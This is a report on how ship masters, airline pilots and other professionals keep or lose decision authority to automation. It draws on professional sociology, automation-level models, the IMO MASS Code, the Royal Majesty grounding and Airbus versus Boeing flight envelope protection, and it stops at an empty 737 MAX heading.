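# How captains, pilots, surgeons and air traffic controllers keep or lose decisions to machines

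## What is reserved authority, and which parts of a decision can a machine take?

Reserved authority is a profession's right to make a certain kind of decision that no one else may make for it. The profession claims the right, and the law usually backs the claim. Four professions that now work alongside capable machines hold rights of this kind:

- The master, as the law calls the captain of a merchant ship, commands the ship and has the last word on its safety.
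- The pilot in command, who is legally responsible for a flight, has the final say over what the aircraft does.
- The surgeon conducts the operation, deciding where to cut, how far to go and when to stop.
- The air traffic controller decides how to maintain separation, which means keeping aircraft at least a set distance apart.

In all four fields, engineers have built machines that can propose such decisions or carry them out, and sometimes overrule the person who has the right to make them. What happens to that right depends on which part of the decision the machine takes and what the person can still do about it.

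### Where the right comes from

The sociologist Everett Hughes, who studied occupations from the late 1930s onward, held that a successful occupation claims both a license and a mandate from the rest of society. *The Social Drama of Daily Work* (Schneewind, 2024) describes a license as a monopoly or near-monopoly on doing certain work, earning a living from it, and judging who is fit to do it. The law may grant the license, as it gives American physicians a monopoly on surgery, or the public may accept it without a law. A mandate is the authority to tell other people how to act and think in matters related to that work. Hughes allowed that a mandate might be as small as getting others to stand back and leave the workers "a bit of elbow room". The modern physician's mandate extends much further, to supervising a hospital's nurses and technicians.

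A profession has a stronger claim to reserved authority when its work is dangerous. Schneewind notes that pharmacists may handle poisons because society needs somebody who knows how to control them, and much the same reasoning supports the authority of captains and surgeons. A license also protects its holders, since others judge their work by standards that the profession helped to set. An automatic system can challenge both a profession's claim to the work and its claim to set the standards. If a system flies an approach to landing by a standard that its manufacturer wrote, pilots face competition for the work and for the right to define good flying.

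The sociologist Andrew Abbott put rivalry between professions at the centre of professional life. He called a profession's recognised control over a kind of work its jurisdiction. Professions compete for jurisdiction in law, in the workplace and in public opinion, and most contests end in compromise because full control is scarce. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) lists the five compromises Abbott distinguished. The established profession may keep control and take on the newcomers as subordinates, or keep control of the knowledge and let others practise. The two professions may divide the task into interdependent parts of equal standing, or serve different clients. In the weakest arrangement, a profession keeps only an advisory right to interpret or partly modify what another does.

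Only doctors used to prescribe medicines, but some countries now share the work with nurses in different ways. In some, a qualified nurse may assess the patient, make the diagnosis and write the prescription. Kroezen and colleagues count this as full jurisdiction for both professions, which is very rare. In others, a doctor makes the diagnosis and a nurse then prescribes in partnership with the doctor. Under a third arrangement, a team of doctors, pharmacists and nurses controls the knowledge by writing a protocol in advance, and a nurse supplies the named medicines strictly within its terms. This arrangement is the closest to automation, in which people write the rules beforehand and a machine applies them to each case. Kroezen and colleagues reviewed 124 publications and found that jurisdiction stayed mostly with doctors in most countries, and that nurses appeared to gain wider rights where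 efficiency was the motive for the change.

A machine cannot hold a license or campaign for one, so the profession's competitors are the people behind the machine, such as the manufacturer, the employer, the regulator, or a neighbouring profession that picks up the work. It may matter little to the person losing control whether it goes to a machine or to other people. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) considered "free flight", which would give pilots more say over their routes and the separation between aircraft. It suggested that a controller's perceived loss of authority might pose the same problems for workstation design whether the authority went to pilots or to automation.

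Professions also give work away willingly. Abbott thought they needed to pass "dangerously routine work" to assistants so that what remained would still look expert. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from interviews with 32 staff at five English cancer centres. The staff used AI tools to outline the healthy organs that a radiation beam must spare, which can mean drawing boundaries on up to a hundred images from one patient's scan. They were overwhelmingly positive about the tools, and one oncologist said the department could no longer do without AI. By contrast, radiologists in an earlier study by Scarbrough and colleagues had seen diagnostic AI as an intruder on their jurisdiction. The radiotherapy staff handed over a tedious task, but the oncologist still evaluates and approves every contour. The centres had all used the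 tools for at least a year, so the interviews are less informative about places where adoption stalled.

### Formal and effective authority

The oncologist's approval is meaningful only if the oncologist can tell a good contour from a bad one and has time to look. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from "real" authority, the effective control over decisions. Effective authority is a plainer name for the second. It requires information, time, skill and a working means to act, and a person can lose any of these without any change in the law. Someone who keeps the formal right without the practical ability has nominal authority.

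In Aghion and Tirole's theory, real authority depends on who has the information. A superior who knows less than a subordinate often does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, and overload and urgency give the superior more reason to accept it.

The two kinds of authority can differ widely. Suppose a supervisor may refuse any proposal but learns enough to judge it in only a fraction *E* of cases, and approves whatever the subordinate proposes in the rest. Suppose also that the subordinate knows the right course in a fraction *e* of cases, and that the two fractions are independent. The subordinate's informed choice then prevails in (1 − *E*) × *e* of all cases. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.95, that is 76% of cases, while the supervisor, who has the right to decide all of them, makes an informed decision in only 20%.

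The same calculation applies when a machine takes the subordinate's place. A machine that works faster or handles more cases per hour lowers *E*, even if the rules stay the same. But in a firm, real authority also encourages subordinates to show initiative, which partly makes up for the superior's loss of control. Software doesn't need that encouragement, so any gain has to come from better or cheaper decisions.

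### The parts of a decision

"Who decides?" is too coarse a question for most machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. In this model, each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system may gather data with no human help and have no part in the choice. The stages fit Abbott's theory rather well. He holds that a profession bases its claim on knowledge that lets it "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it" (quoted in *Muscling in and Making Space*, a 2025 article on the surgical care of older people), and a machine can take part in any of those steps.

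People can lose effective authority without anyone noticing when a machine takes over the early stages of a decision, which look harmless. The National Research Council listed filtering as one way to automate information. A display can highlight the two aircraft most likely to come into conflict, or it can hide aircraft the software rates as irrelevant. Controllers keep full formal authority over a hidden aircraft, but they are unlikely to use it.

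Reserved authority also involves a fifth part, the power to prevent an action or stop it once it has begun. A human action that stops or replaces what the machine is doing is called an override. A machine can also have this power over a person, as when flight control software keeps a pilot from stalling the aircraft. A person may keep only this power after machines have taken the other four parts, but it is hard to know when to stop something one has not been following.

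For the choosing stage, engineers often use a ten-level scale that goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In the National Research Council's version, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 to level 9 it acts first and is less and less required to inform the human afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the human.

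The step from 5 to 6 matters most for reserved authority. At both levels the machine may propose the same action, but if the person does not respond because they are busy, confused or out of the room, a level 5 machine does nothing and a level 6 machine acts. Which level is safer depends on whether doing nothing is safe. The National Research Council proposed keeping the level of automation low where the outcome is uncertain and the risk high. A computer could hand an aircraft over to the next controller with predictable results, but the result of sending the aircraft an instruction was less predictable, because the pilot might be unable to comply or might follow it wrongly.

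Researchers disagree about how much such scales explain. In an exchange with the human factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The stages and levels are safer to use for describing who does what than for predicting how well the work will go.

### One change of altitude

An airliner is flying at 33,000 feet but would burn less fuel at 35,000. The crew can fly the climb by hand or have the autopilot fly it. A hypothetical system could instead look for better altitudes, get the controller's clearance over a data link, announce the climb on a screen and begin it after thirty seconds unless a pilot cancels.

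| Part of the decision | By hand | Autopilot on the pilot's command | System that acts unless stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Pilot reads the instruments and talks to the controller | Pilot, in the same way | System collects weight, wind, fuel and clearance |
| Analysing | Pilot works out whether the climb is possible and worthwhile | Pilot, often with a computer's figures | System |
| Choosing | Pilot | Pilot, who sets 35,000 feet and engages the climb | System |
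| Acting | Pilot raises the nose, adds thrust and levels off | Autopilot | System, through the autopilot |
| Stopping | Pilot levels off early | Pilot disconnects the autopilot or sets another altitude | Pilot cancels within thirty seconds or takes over later |

Even a pilot who climbs by hand relies on instruments for most of what they know. The climb also involves two reserved rights, the pilot's right to choose it and the controller's right to agree first that the space above is free. When the autopilot takes over, it carries out the climb, which is most of the visible work, but the pilot's choice still governs the flight.

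With the third system, the pilot can only stop the climb. On a quiet night, with the reasons for the climb on the screen, thirty seconds may be enough to notice rough air ahead and refuse. If the crew is dealing with an electrical fault, the thirty seconds may pass before anyone reads the message, and the aircraft climbs without a human having decided that it should. Requiring a pilot to press "accept" would prevent this, and a missed message would then only mean burning some extra fuel. If the climb were meant to avoid another aircraft, a missed message could kill everyone on board, and the case for a machine that acts without waiting for approval would be much stronger.

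### Four outcomes

Once a machine has entered a decision, the human's authority over it can end up in one of four conditions.

- Kept: the human decides and acts, as in the climb by hand.
- Absorbed: the machine does work and the human still decides. The autopilot climb belongs here, and so does the oncologist who approves contours that software has drawn.
- Transferred: the machine's choice binds. The imaginary system would reach this point if its designers removed the cancel button, or if the airline ordered crews never to press it.
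- Nominal: the human decides on paper only. The same system, with its button in place, produces this outcome whenever crews lack the time or the information to use it.

The labels apply to single decisions, because one profession can keep some decisions, have others absorbed and lose a few outright in the same working day.

Absorbed and nominal authority are hard to tell apart from outside because the rulebook and the screen may be identical in both cases. One clue is how often the human changes what the machine produces. Baeza and colleagues cite surveys in which most clinicians reported having to amend the AI's contours, which suggests they were checking them. An approver who never changes anything may have an excellent machine or may have stopped checking, and finding out which would take a trial with deliberate errors. The difference between transferred and nominal authority matters for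 deciding who is responsible. When authority has been openly transferred, the rules match the practice and people can argue about who should answer for the machine, but when it is nominal, the law may still hold the captain or surgeon responsible for a choice they had no real chance to make.

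## How have ship captains kept command while others took over more of the decisions?

A captain's authority once depended on being far from the ship's owners. A sailing ship bound for Bombay or Valparaíso was out of their reach for months, so they had to trust the captain with the business as well as the navigation. The captain found cargoes for the return voyage, agreed the price for carrying them, bought stores and paid for repairs. English law let a captain in distress borrow money against the ship or sell part of the cargo, but only if there was no time to consult the owners.

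Telegraph cables took most commercial decisions away from ships' masters. By 1872 the cables linked London with North America, India and Australia, and an owner or broker could arrange a ship's next cargo from an office. Ships put in at ports such as Falmouth to collect their orders. Masters' legal power to act for an absent owner also shrank as owners became easier to reach. Radio later let owners contact ships at sea. In the 1950s meteorologists ashore began selling advice on the best route across an ocean, and from 1982 the Inmarsat satellites gave merchant ships dependable telephone and telex links. A company can now watch a ship's position, speed and fuel use from its office and query a detour the same day.

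Others now openly make the commercial decisions that captains once made. Routing is harder to classify because it affects both cost and safety. In 1994 the master of the Hill Harmony twice crossed the Pacific from Vancouver to Japan by a longer southern track, against the orders of the company that had hired the ship. The company was following a weather-routing firm's advice, but the master had met heavy weather farther north on an earlier voyage. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 2000 that the company could choose the ocean route unless the master had a sound safety reason to refuse, and found that this master had none.

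### The law that protects the captain's judgement

People who can contact a ship can also pressure its master over safety decisions. In March 1978 the tanker Amoco Cadiz lost its steering off Brittany, and its master waited for approval from the owner's office in Chicago before accepting a tug's salvage terms. The ship ran aground that night and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil, though a quicker agreement might not have saved it. The following year the assembly of the United Nations shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO), called on governments to stop owners and charterers from constraining masters' safety decisions. It also called for masters to be protected from unjustified dismissal for making those decisions.

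The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Masters in the company had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers ashore had dismissed the request. Disasters like this led IMO to adopt the International Safety Management (ISM) Code in 1993. The code requires a shipping company to run a documented safety system. Under paragraph 5.2, that system must state that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility to make decisions" on safety and pollution prevention, and may call on the company for help. The code became compulsory for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers in 1998 and for most other cargo ships in 2002.

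A second rule, regulation V/34-1 of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), bars the owner, the charterer, the operating company and "any other person" from preventing or restricting a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. An earlier version dates from 1995, the year after the ferry Estonia sank in a storm, killing 852 people. It covered safe navigation, especially in bad weather. IMO adopted the broader wording in 2004 as part of a package on people in distress at sea, three years after Australia refused to let the Norwegian ship Tampa land the 433 people it had rescued.

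The two rules settle in advance who decides when a captain and an office disagree about danger, but neither gives the captain back the choice of cargo, port or schedule. The SOLAS regulation also lacks the protection against dismissal that IMO had wanted in 1979, so a captain on a short contract may still hesitate to delay a ship.

### The harbour pilot

Pilotage is a much older form of delegation, in which the captain hands over the handling of the ship itself. A harbour pilot knows the local channels and currents better than a visiting captain, and in many ports the law requires ships to take one. The pilot comes aboard, agrees a plan with the captain and usually gives the steering and engine orders until the ship reaches its berth or the open sea. Under the STCW Convention, which sets international standards for seafarers' training and watchkeeping, the pilot's presence does not relieve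 the captain of duties for the ship's safety. A captain who sees the pilot heading for danger can take over.

Captains keep command while a pilot directs the ship because they stand beside the pilot, hear each order and have the seamanship to recognise most bad ones. The well-known exception is the Panama Canal, where the canal's pilot controls the ship's navigation and movement, and the canal authority accepts liability for some of the damage that may result.

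A master may still be unable to judge a pilot's medical condition, because listening to the pilot's orders is a weak check on it. The cruise ship Star Princess struck Poundstone Rock in Alaska in June 1995, and repairs and lost service cost about $27 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Liberian Passenger Ship Star Princess on Poundstone Rock* (1997) treats the pilot's physical fitness for duty as a major safety issue.

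### The Royal Majesty

Thirteen days before the Star Princess accident, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground with its own officers in charge on the bridge. It was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, and its autopilot was following a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was when it struck a shoal east of Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

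Someone had moved the Royal Majesty's GPS antenna several months before the accident, and the NTSB found that its cable now ran where people could kick it. The ship left at noon on 9 June, according to *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, a book chapter on the accident. About 52 minutes later, the cable connection had separated enough that the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its heading, speed and last known position. The NTSB found that the autopilot wasn't programmed to detect the change. It kept steering by these estimates and no longer corrected for wind, current or sea.

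A wind from the east-northeast pushed the ship off its track. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995) puts the grounding at about 22:25 on 10 June, so the fault had gone unnoticed for more than 33 hours. The drift averaged only half a mile an hour, too slow for anyone to feel. The autopilot had an off-track alarm, which NTSB found set to a limit of 200 metres. But the alarm worked by comparing positions, and the receiver was sending dead-reckoned positions instead of satellite fixes, so the comparison showed nothing wrong.

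The officers had other ways to catch the error. The bridge had a second receiver that used Loran-C, a radio system with transmitters on land. Comparing the two positions would have exposed the error, but the officers regularly plotted the GPS positions and did not compare them with the Loran-C ones. Small letters on the GPS display indicated dead reckoning, but nobody acted on them. On the last evening the chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy that marked the approach to Boston, without confirming it by eye. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master the ship had passed it. Lookouts reported lights, and later discoloured water, that did not fit the ship's supposed position, but the second officer did not change course.

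The master kept every formal power on this voyage and could have ordered a new course at any moment. No machine overruled anyone, but the equipment had taken over the gathering of information. When the master tried to check by asking about the buoy, the officer who answered trusted the same display. The NTSB linked the officers' performance to equipment whose design induced errors and to a poor layout of displays, not just to carelessness. It also listed weak international standards for training and for integrated bridge systems among the contributing factors.

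### A captain in every mode, possibly ashore

By the 2020s, shipping companies were testing vessels whose captain might not be on board. In response, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) in May 2026, and it has been in effect as a voluntary code since 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). It can apply even to a ship with people on board, if remote or autonomous technology performs functions that the crew would otherwise perform. The MASS Code defines a "control action" as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing it, the same four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished.

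Its rules on command are short:

- A human master is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene.
- The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre, but should be on board if any crew or other people are there.
- Several masters may serve in turn during one voyage, but only one should be responsible at any given time.
- At a handover to or between remote centres, the incoming master should have enough time, resources and procedures to understand the situation and know both the ship and the centre before taking responsibility.

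A captain must be on board whenever anyone else is, even if the only other people on a cargo ship are three technicians. The captain can command from ashore only when nobody is aboard, so an owner who reduces a crew step by step has to keep the captain on the ship until everyone else has left.

Each ship must have one responsible master, but the manning chapter does not say how many ships one master may command. A remote centre may operate several vessels, each with its own manning document, under a joint plan that the authorities approve. A master responsible for four ships has less time to examine each system's proposals, and will make an informed decision in a smaller share of cases. Whether that share stays high enough will depend on the national authorities that approve the manning documents.

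To oversee the system, the crew and remote operators should be able to understand its output, verify the decisions it initiates, and intervene or override. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take control, and the master should receive alerts at all times. The override for the navigation system should be simple, work independently of that system and take effect immediately. Only one location can have control at a time, and displays on the ship and ashore should show which one.

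How much the captain actually decides varies with the navigational task. The table shows what an autonomous system may do in each.

| Decision | What the system may do | What the master does |
|---|---|---|
| Voyage plan | Draft a plan from charts and other data | Verifies and approves the plan before the system can use it |
| Change to the plan | Warn that conditions call for a deviation | Approves any modification |
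| Avoiding a collision | Assess the risk, choose a manoeuvre under the collision regulations and carry it out | Can override |
| Following the route | Steer within set limits and report progress | Can override |

On the ten-level scale, the voyage plan is at level 5, where nothing happens without a human's approval. Collision avoidance can be at level 6 or above, because the system may act while the captain is still reading the alert. The difference makes sense because a ship can usually wait for its captain to approve a plan, but not when another ship is bearing down on it. In the kind of emergency where command has traditionally mattered most, the captain may therefore only be able to stop a manoeuvre.

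A master ashore can use that power only through a working data link. If the link fails, the ship should enter a "fallback state" in which it should avoid harming people, other ships or the environment. Its designers define this state beforehand, and the authorities review it. Until the link returns, the master cannot reach the ship, just as owners once could not, and the ship follows choices that people made months or years earlier.

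The "overriding authority" of the ISM Code is now a single line in the list of things a company's safety system should take into account. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records that the committee saw no need, at this stage, for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks and duties. Companies must therefore decide, subject to approval, what a remote operator may do for the captain.

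Working from a late draft of the MASS Code, Friedman (2026) argued in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that compulsory human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. If a person must always supervise, it is questionable whether any function can be completely autonomous. The contradiction is smaller if "autonomous" means that a system can act without human intervention, since a person may still be free to intervene. Under the Code, crew and operators should always be able to take over an autonomous function "without risk to the outcome of the task". In practice, few people could guarantee this if they took over halfway through a close-quarters manoeuvre they had not been following.

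Ships in current practice are still far from unsupervised. The Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland has operated under human supervision since 2022, Kasimatis reports in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*. The article was published by DNV, a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and certifies them. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), an executive at ABS, another classification society, sees an industry-wide shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones. Both firms stand to gain from certifying autonomous ships, which makes their caution about full autonomy more credible.

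### A capability gap

Leite Neves da Luz argues in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that autonomous ships risk a "capability gap". The MASS Code always names a responsible person, but that person may lack the information, time, authority or means of intervention that the job requires. In this report's terms, a captain in that position would have nominal authority. The paper considers this a more precise account of the danger at sea than the "responsibility gap" often discussed with autonomous machines, which is the worry that no person can fairly answer for harm a machine causes.

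Under Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a state must effectively exercise jurisdiction and control over ships that fly its flag, and each ship must be in the charge of a qualified master and officers. Leite Neves da Luz notes that the convention does not make a captain's legal command depend on being on the bridge, so a state may accept a captain ashore if the arrangement gives that captain real control. That control would then depend on the company's procedures, the sensors, the screens, the data link and the officials who approve the arrangement.

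Article 98 of UNCLOS requires states to make masters help people in danger at sea, and a captain commanding from an office has the same duty as one on the bridge. But a ship without a crew has no one aboard to lower a boat or pull people from the water. The MASS Code therefore provides for rescue equipment that people can use without a crew's help, a safe place for survivors to stay, and a way for them to talk to the remote centre. If the builder leaves these out, the captain still has the duty to rescue but cannot carry it out.

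Leite Neves da Luz divides the capability a captain needs into four parts. The captain needs understandable information, enough time to use it, and clear lines of authority to the operators, the crew and the company. Investigators also need records to work out later whether the captain could realistically have intervened. The MASS Code addresses all four, and the records should be detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions and be kept for at least 30 days.

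The Royal Majesty accident only partly supports this argument. The ship's officers lacked accurate information about their position, partly because of how the equipment was designed. Under the MASS Code, a system should detect when it is operating outside its proper conditions, and the crew should be alerted if a critical system does so. Those two measures might have prevented the accident. But the officers also had a second receiver, a radar, lookouts and more than a day to use them. Before the ship sailed, an inspector could have confirmed that they had the means to understand, verify and override the system. Providing the means of control is therefore only part of the remedy. Officers also have to use them, and the MASS Code addresses this in just one brief provision, that watchkeeping duties should be designed to keep people attentive.

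The responsibility gap also remains in law. The MASS Code does not settle who is liable for damage. Friedman points out that UNCLOS treats marine pollution as caused by humans, so it is unclear whether pollution directly from an autonomous system would count, although states must still prevent pollution from vessels. At the May session, one state raised strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, for ships with higher levels of autonomy. Naming a captain does not resolve these questions and could leave the captain blamed for a system they had no practical way to stop.

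### What captains and seafarers asked for

Captains' and seafarers' organizations took part in drafting the rules for autonomous ships. In March 2025 the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations, the International Transport Workers' Federation and the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, joined Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom in a submission to IMO. The submission, *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), offered a new text and structure for the draft chapter and proposed that the working group build on them. In this submission, at least, the captains' federation and the unions tried to shape the role of people on autonomous ships and did not ask IMO to keep such ships from sailing.

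The final text protects the profession's license, in Hughes's sense, as well as its command. Remote operators must be at least as qualified as the STCW Convention requires, so a company cannot staff a remote centre with people who have only learned the software. A national authority may count remote work as equivalent to sea service when an officer renews a certificate. That helps officers who move ashore, but it could produce captains who have spent years away from a ship.

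The MASS Code lets a national authority treat a remote centre as a place directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that existing watchkeeping rules can apply there. Delegates disagreed about how far this comparison should go. According to IMO, one delegation told the committee that there was too little experience of such centres to decide, and wanted a careful assessment based on actual operations.

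A guarantee of one master for every ship does not protect the jobs of the rest of the crew, so captains could keep their full authority in an industry that employs far fewer sailors. At the same session, the Cook Islands complained that the draft gave too little attention to the human element, and asked how IMO would secure a fair transition for the many seafarers, particularly from developing countries, who may need other work.

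### The road to a binding code

IMO chose a voluntary code so that states could try it out before making it law. Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on a mandatory version begins in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested that the code enter into force in 2036. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 adoption target, which it may revisit.

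The trial period, which IMO calls an experience-building phase, still had no framework in early December 2026. The working group ran out of time to discuss one in May and left it to the committee's next session. That session is scheduled for 14 to 18 December, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), and the group is due to develop the framework there, along with a reporting template and specifications for a shared data store.

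The reporting rules for states will determine how much anyone learns about command. Some delegations want to limit the work of reporting, and developing countries have few experts to spare for it. Leite Neves da Luz wants the trials to cover handovers between centres, poor connections, competing alerts from several ships and attempts to override under time pressure, and expects near misses and failed interventions to be more informative than routine voyages. A count of voyages without casualties would leave out most of this information.

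## How can a pilot have the final say over an aircraft that refuses some commands?

International rules give the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". The wording is in paragraph 2.4 of *Annex 2* (2024), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) repeats the sentence word for word. Under Annex 2, the pilot in command must make sure the flight follows the rules of the air, even when someone else is handling the controls, but may depart from those rules when safety makes it absolutely necessary. The pilot also stays responsible for avoiding a collision, even when the manoeuvre comes from the aircraft's own collision avoidance system.

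Under the American rule, 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), the pilot "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the aircraft's operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in Part 91 as far as the emergency requires. The regulator may ask for a written report afterwards.

Both rules settle disputes between people. A captain can refuse a controller's instruction or an airline's request when safety requires it, but neither rule requires a manufacturer to build an aircraft that follows every movement of the controls. The general permission to break rules in an emergency doesn't cover software, which applies the same limit in routine flight and seconds before a crash unless its designers wrote an exception.

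Pilots claim more than the law gives them. The European Cockpit Association's August 2025 paper, *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, calls the airline pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport. The association, which represents pilots' unions across Europe, reserves for pilots the final decision on a flight's safety, the power to override automation, and the right to depart from procedures in an emergency. It also wants designers to build automation that assists pilots and shows them clearly what it is doing, and regulators to audit whether airlines respect pilots' authority. In Hughes's terms this is a wide mandate, since it covers how other people design aircraft and run companies.

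The association lists three threats to that authority. Automation can erode flying skills and override pilots' judgement, as the association says happened on the Boeing 737 MAX. Airlines can press pilots to save money, and fear of blame or prosecution can make them hesitate. The association asserts that automation cannot match human judgement but offers no test of the claim, and its members' jobs depend on whether it is true.

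### Hard limits and soft limits

In older airliners, cables and hydraulics carry the pilot's movements to the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which work out how far to move the surfaces. This makes envelope protection possible, which is software that stops or discourages a pilot from exceeding limits such as stall angle, bank or load. Airbus gave the A320, which entered service in 1988, hard limits that the pilot cannot exceed in normal operation. Boeing gave the 777, which entered service in 1995, soft limits that discourage the pilot from exceeding them but still allow it.

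The protection against stalling shows how a hard limit works. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too large. FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a guide for users of a flight simulator, describes what happens as a pilot keeps pulling back:

1. Above a first threshold, the position of the stick sets the angle of attack directly. The automatic trim stops, so the nose tends to drop unless the pilot keeps pulling.
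2. At a larger angle, the automatic throttle applies the thrust for an aborted landing.
3. With the stick fully back, the aircraft holds a maximum angle short of the stall and goes no further.

The 777 meets the same pull with warnings and a heavier control column, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can stall it.

| | Airbus A320, normal operation | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Stops at 67° with the stick fully over, and returns to 33° if the pilot lets go | Control wheel pushes back beyond about 35°, but the pilot can push harder |
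| Load | Stops at 2.5 g (two and a half times the aircraft's weight) with flaps up | No fixed stop, and the column gets heavier |
| Angle of attack | Stops short of the stall | Warnings and rising force, then a stall if the pilot persists |
| Way out | No single switch | A guarded switch on the overhead panel turns off the flight computers |

These limits depend on working sensors and computers. According to Airbus (2023), the protections keep working after any single failure, but some combinations of failures remove some or all of them. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* describes how they are lost in steps until the stick controls the surfaces without any protection. An Airbus pilot may therefore lose the protection when several other things have already gone wrong. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic and the stall protection was lost. The crew then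 stalled the aircraft and it fell into the sea, killing 228 people.

The argument for hard limits is that they let a frightened pilot demand the aircraft's full performance without fear of breaking it. On 20 December 1995 an American Airlines 757, an older design without these limits, hit a mountain near Cali in Colombia, and 159 people died. The crew had pulled up after a ground warning, but too unevenly to get the best climb, and with the speed brakes still out. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) quotes the accident report's estimate that perfect control of the nose could have put the aircraft 300 feet above the point of impact. When an Airbus pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers hold the best permitted angle and retract the speed brakes.

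Rogers, who chaired a committee of the main American pilots' union, supports soft limits by citing an earlier loss of control. In February 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out of the dive at roughly 5 g, which damaged the tail, and landed in San Francisco. With a cap of 2.5 g they would have needed more height to recover. But an aircraft with a hard limit on bank might never have rolled over.

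Rogers's committee also compared the two designs by flying escapes from imaginary mountains in an A330 and a 777. The 777's soft limits gave no distinct advantage, and pilots reached their targets faster and more consistently in the Airbus. Until then, no American airline that flew Airbuses had thought it prudent to follow the manufacturer's advice to pull the stick all the way back. The test team still preferred the 777's limits, a judgement Rogers calls subjective, because a situation might arise that the designers had not foreseen.

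In September 1993 an A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw and aquaplaned. Its software withheld reverse thrust until both main wheels carried weight, and by then too little runway was left. Two people died. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze as it climbed out of Bilbao. The computers relied on the two frozen sensors because their readings agreed, and lowered the nose to prevent a stall, although the aircraft wasn't stalling. It lost about 4,000 feet. The crew had to keep pulling back on the sidestick until they exchanged messages with technicians on the ground and switched off one of the units that supplied the data.

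The union doubted that Airbus had set the load limit correctly, since the strain on a wing depends on weight multiplied by load. An A320 weighing 169,750 pounds at take-off has to support 424,375 pounds at 2.5 g, and the regulations require it to withstand 50% more, or about 636,560 pounds. Once it has burned enough fuel to weigh 130,000 pounds, it would reach that force at 4.9 g (636,560 / 130,000), but the software still limits it to 2.5 g. Rogers concedes that the engineering analysis supported only 3.8 g, so nobody could assure a pilot that the wings would hold at 4.9 g. The committee proposed hard limits that the pilot could switch off with a button, so the pilot would decide whether to take that risk.

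Some limits are meant to save the airline money rather than protect the aircraft. Rogers describes an operator that had the engine software on its A319s capped at 22,000 pounds of thrust, although the aircraft's certificate allowed 23,500, and attributes such caps to saving fuel and reducing engine wear. Here the captain loses the final say to the airline, which set the cap before the flight in software the captain could not change. In simulator trials at United Airlines, an A320 caught by a sudden change of wind lost an average of 495 feet with weaker engines and 395 feet with stronger ones. McDonnell Douglas let MD-90 pilots get the extra thrust by pushing the throttles through a bar.

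Accident rates do not show whether limits that pilots can push past are better than limits they can't. Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection, but it lists the 777 and 787 among aircraft with the technology. Those generations also brought better displays and warnings, so the figure is good evidence only for the whole package.

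The limits built into an Airbus openly transfer some of the pilot's authority to the designers. Pilots learn these limits in training and can predict what the aircraft will do. Rogers asked whether a pilot whose controls are capped still has the "final authority" described in section 91.3, but that legal question has not kept pilots from flying thousands of these aircraft.

### The 737 MAX

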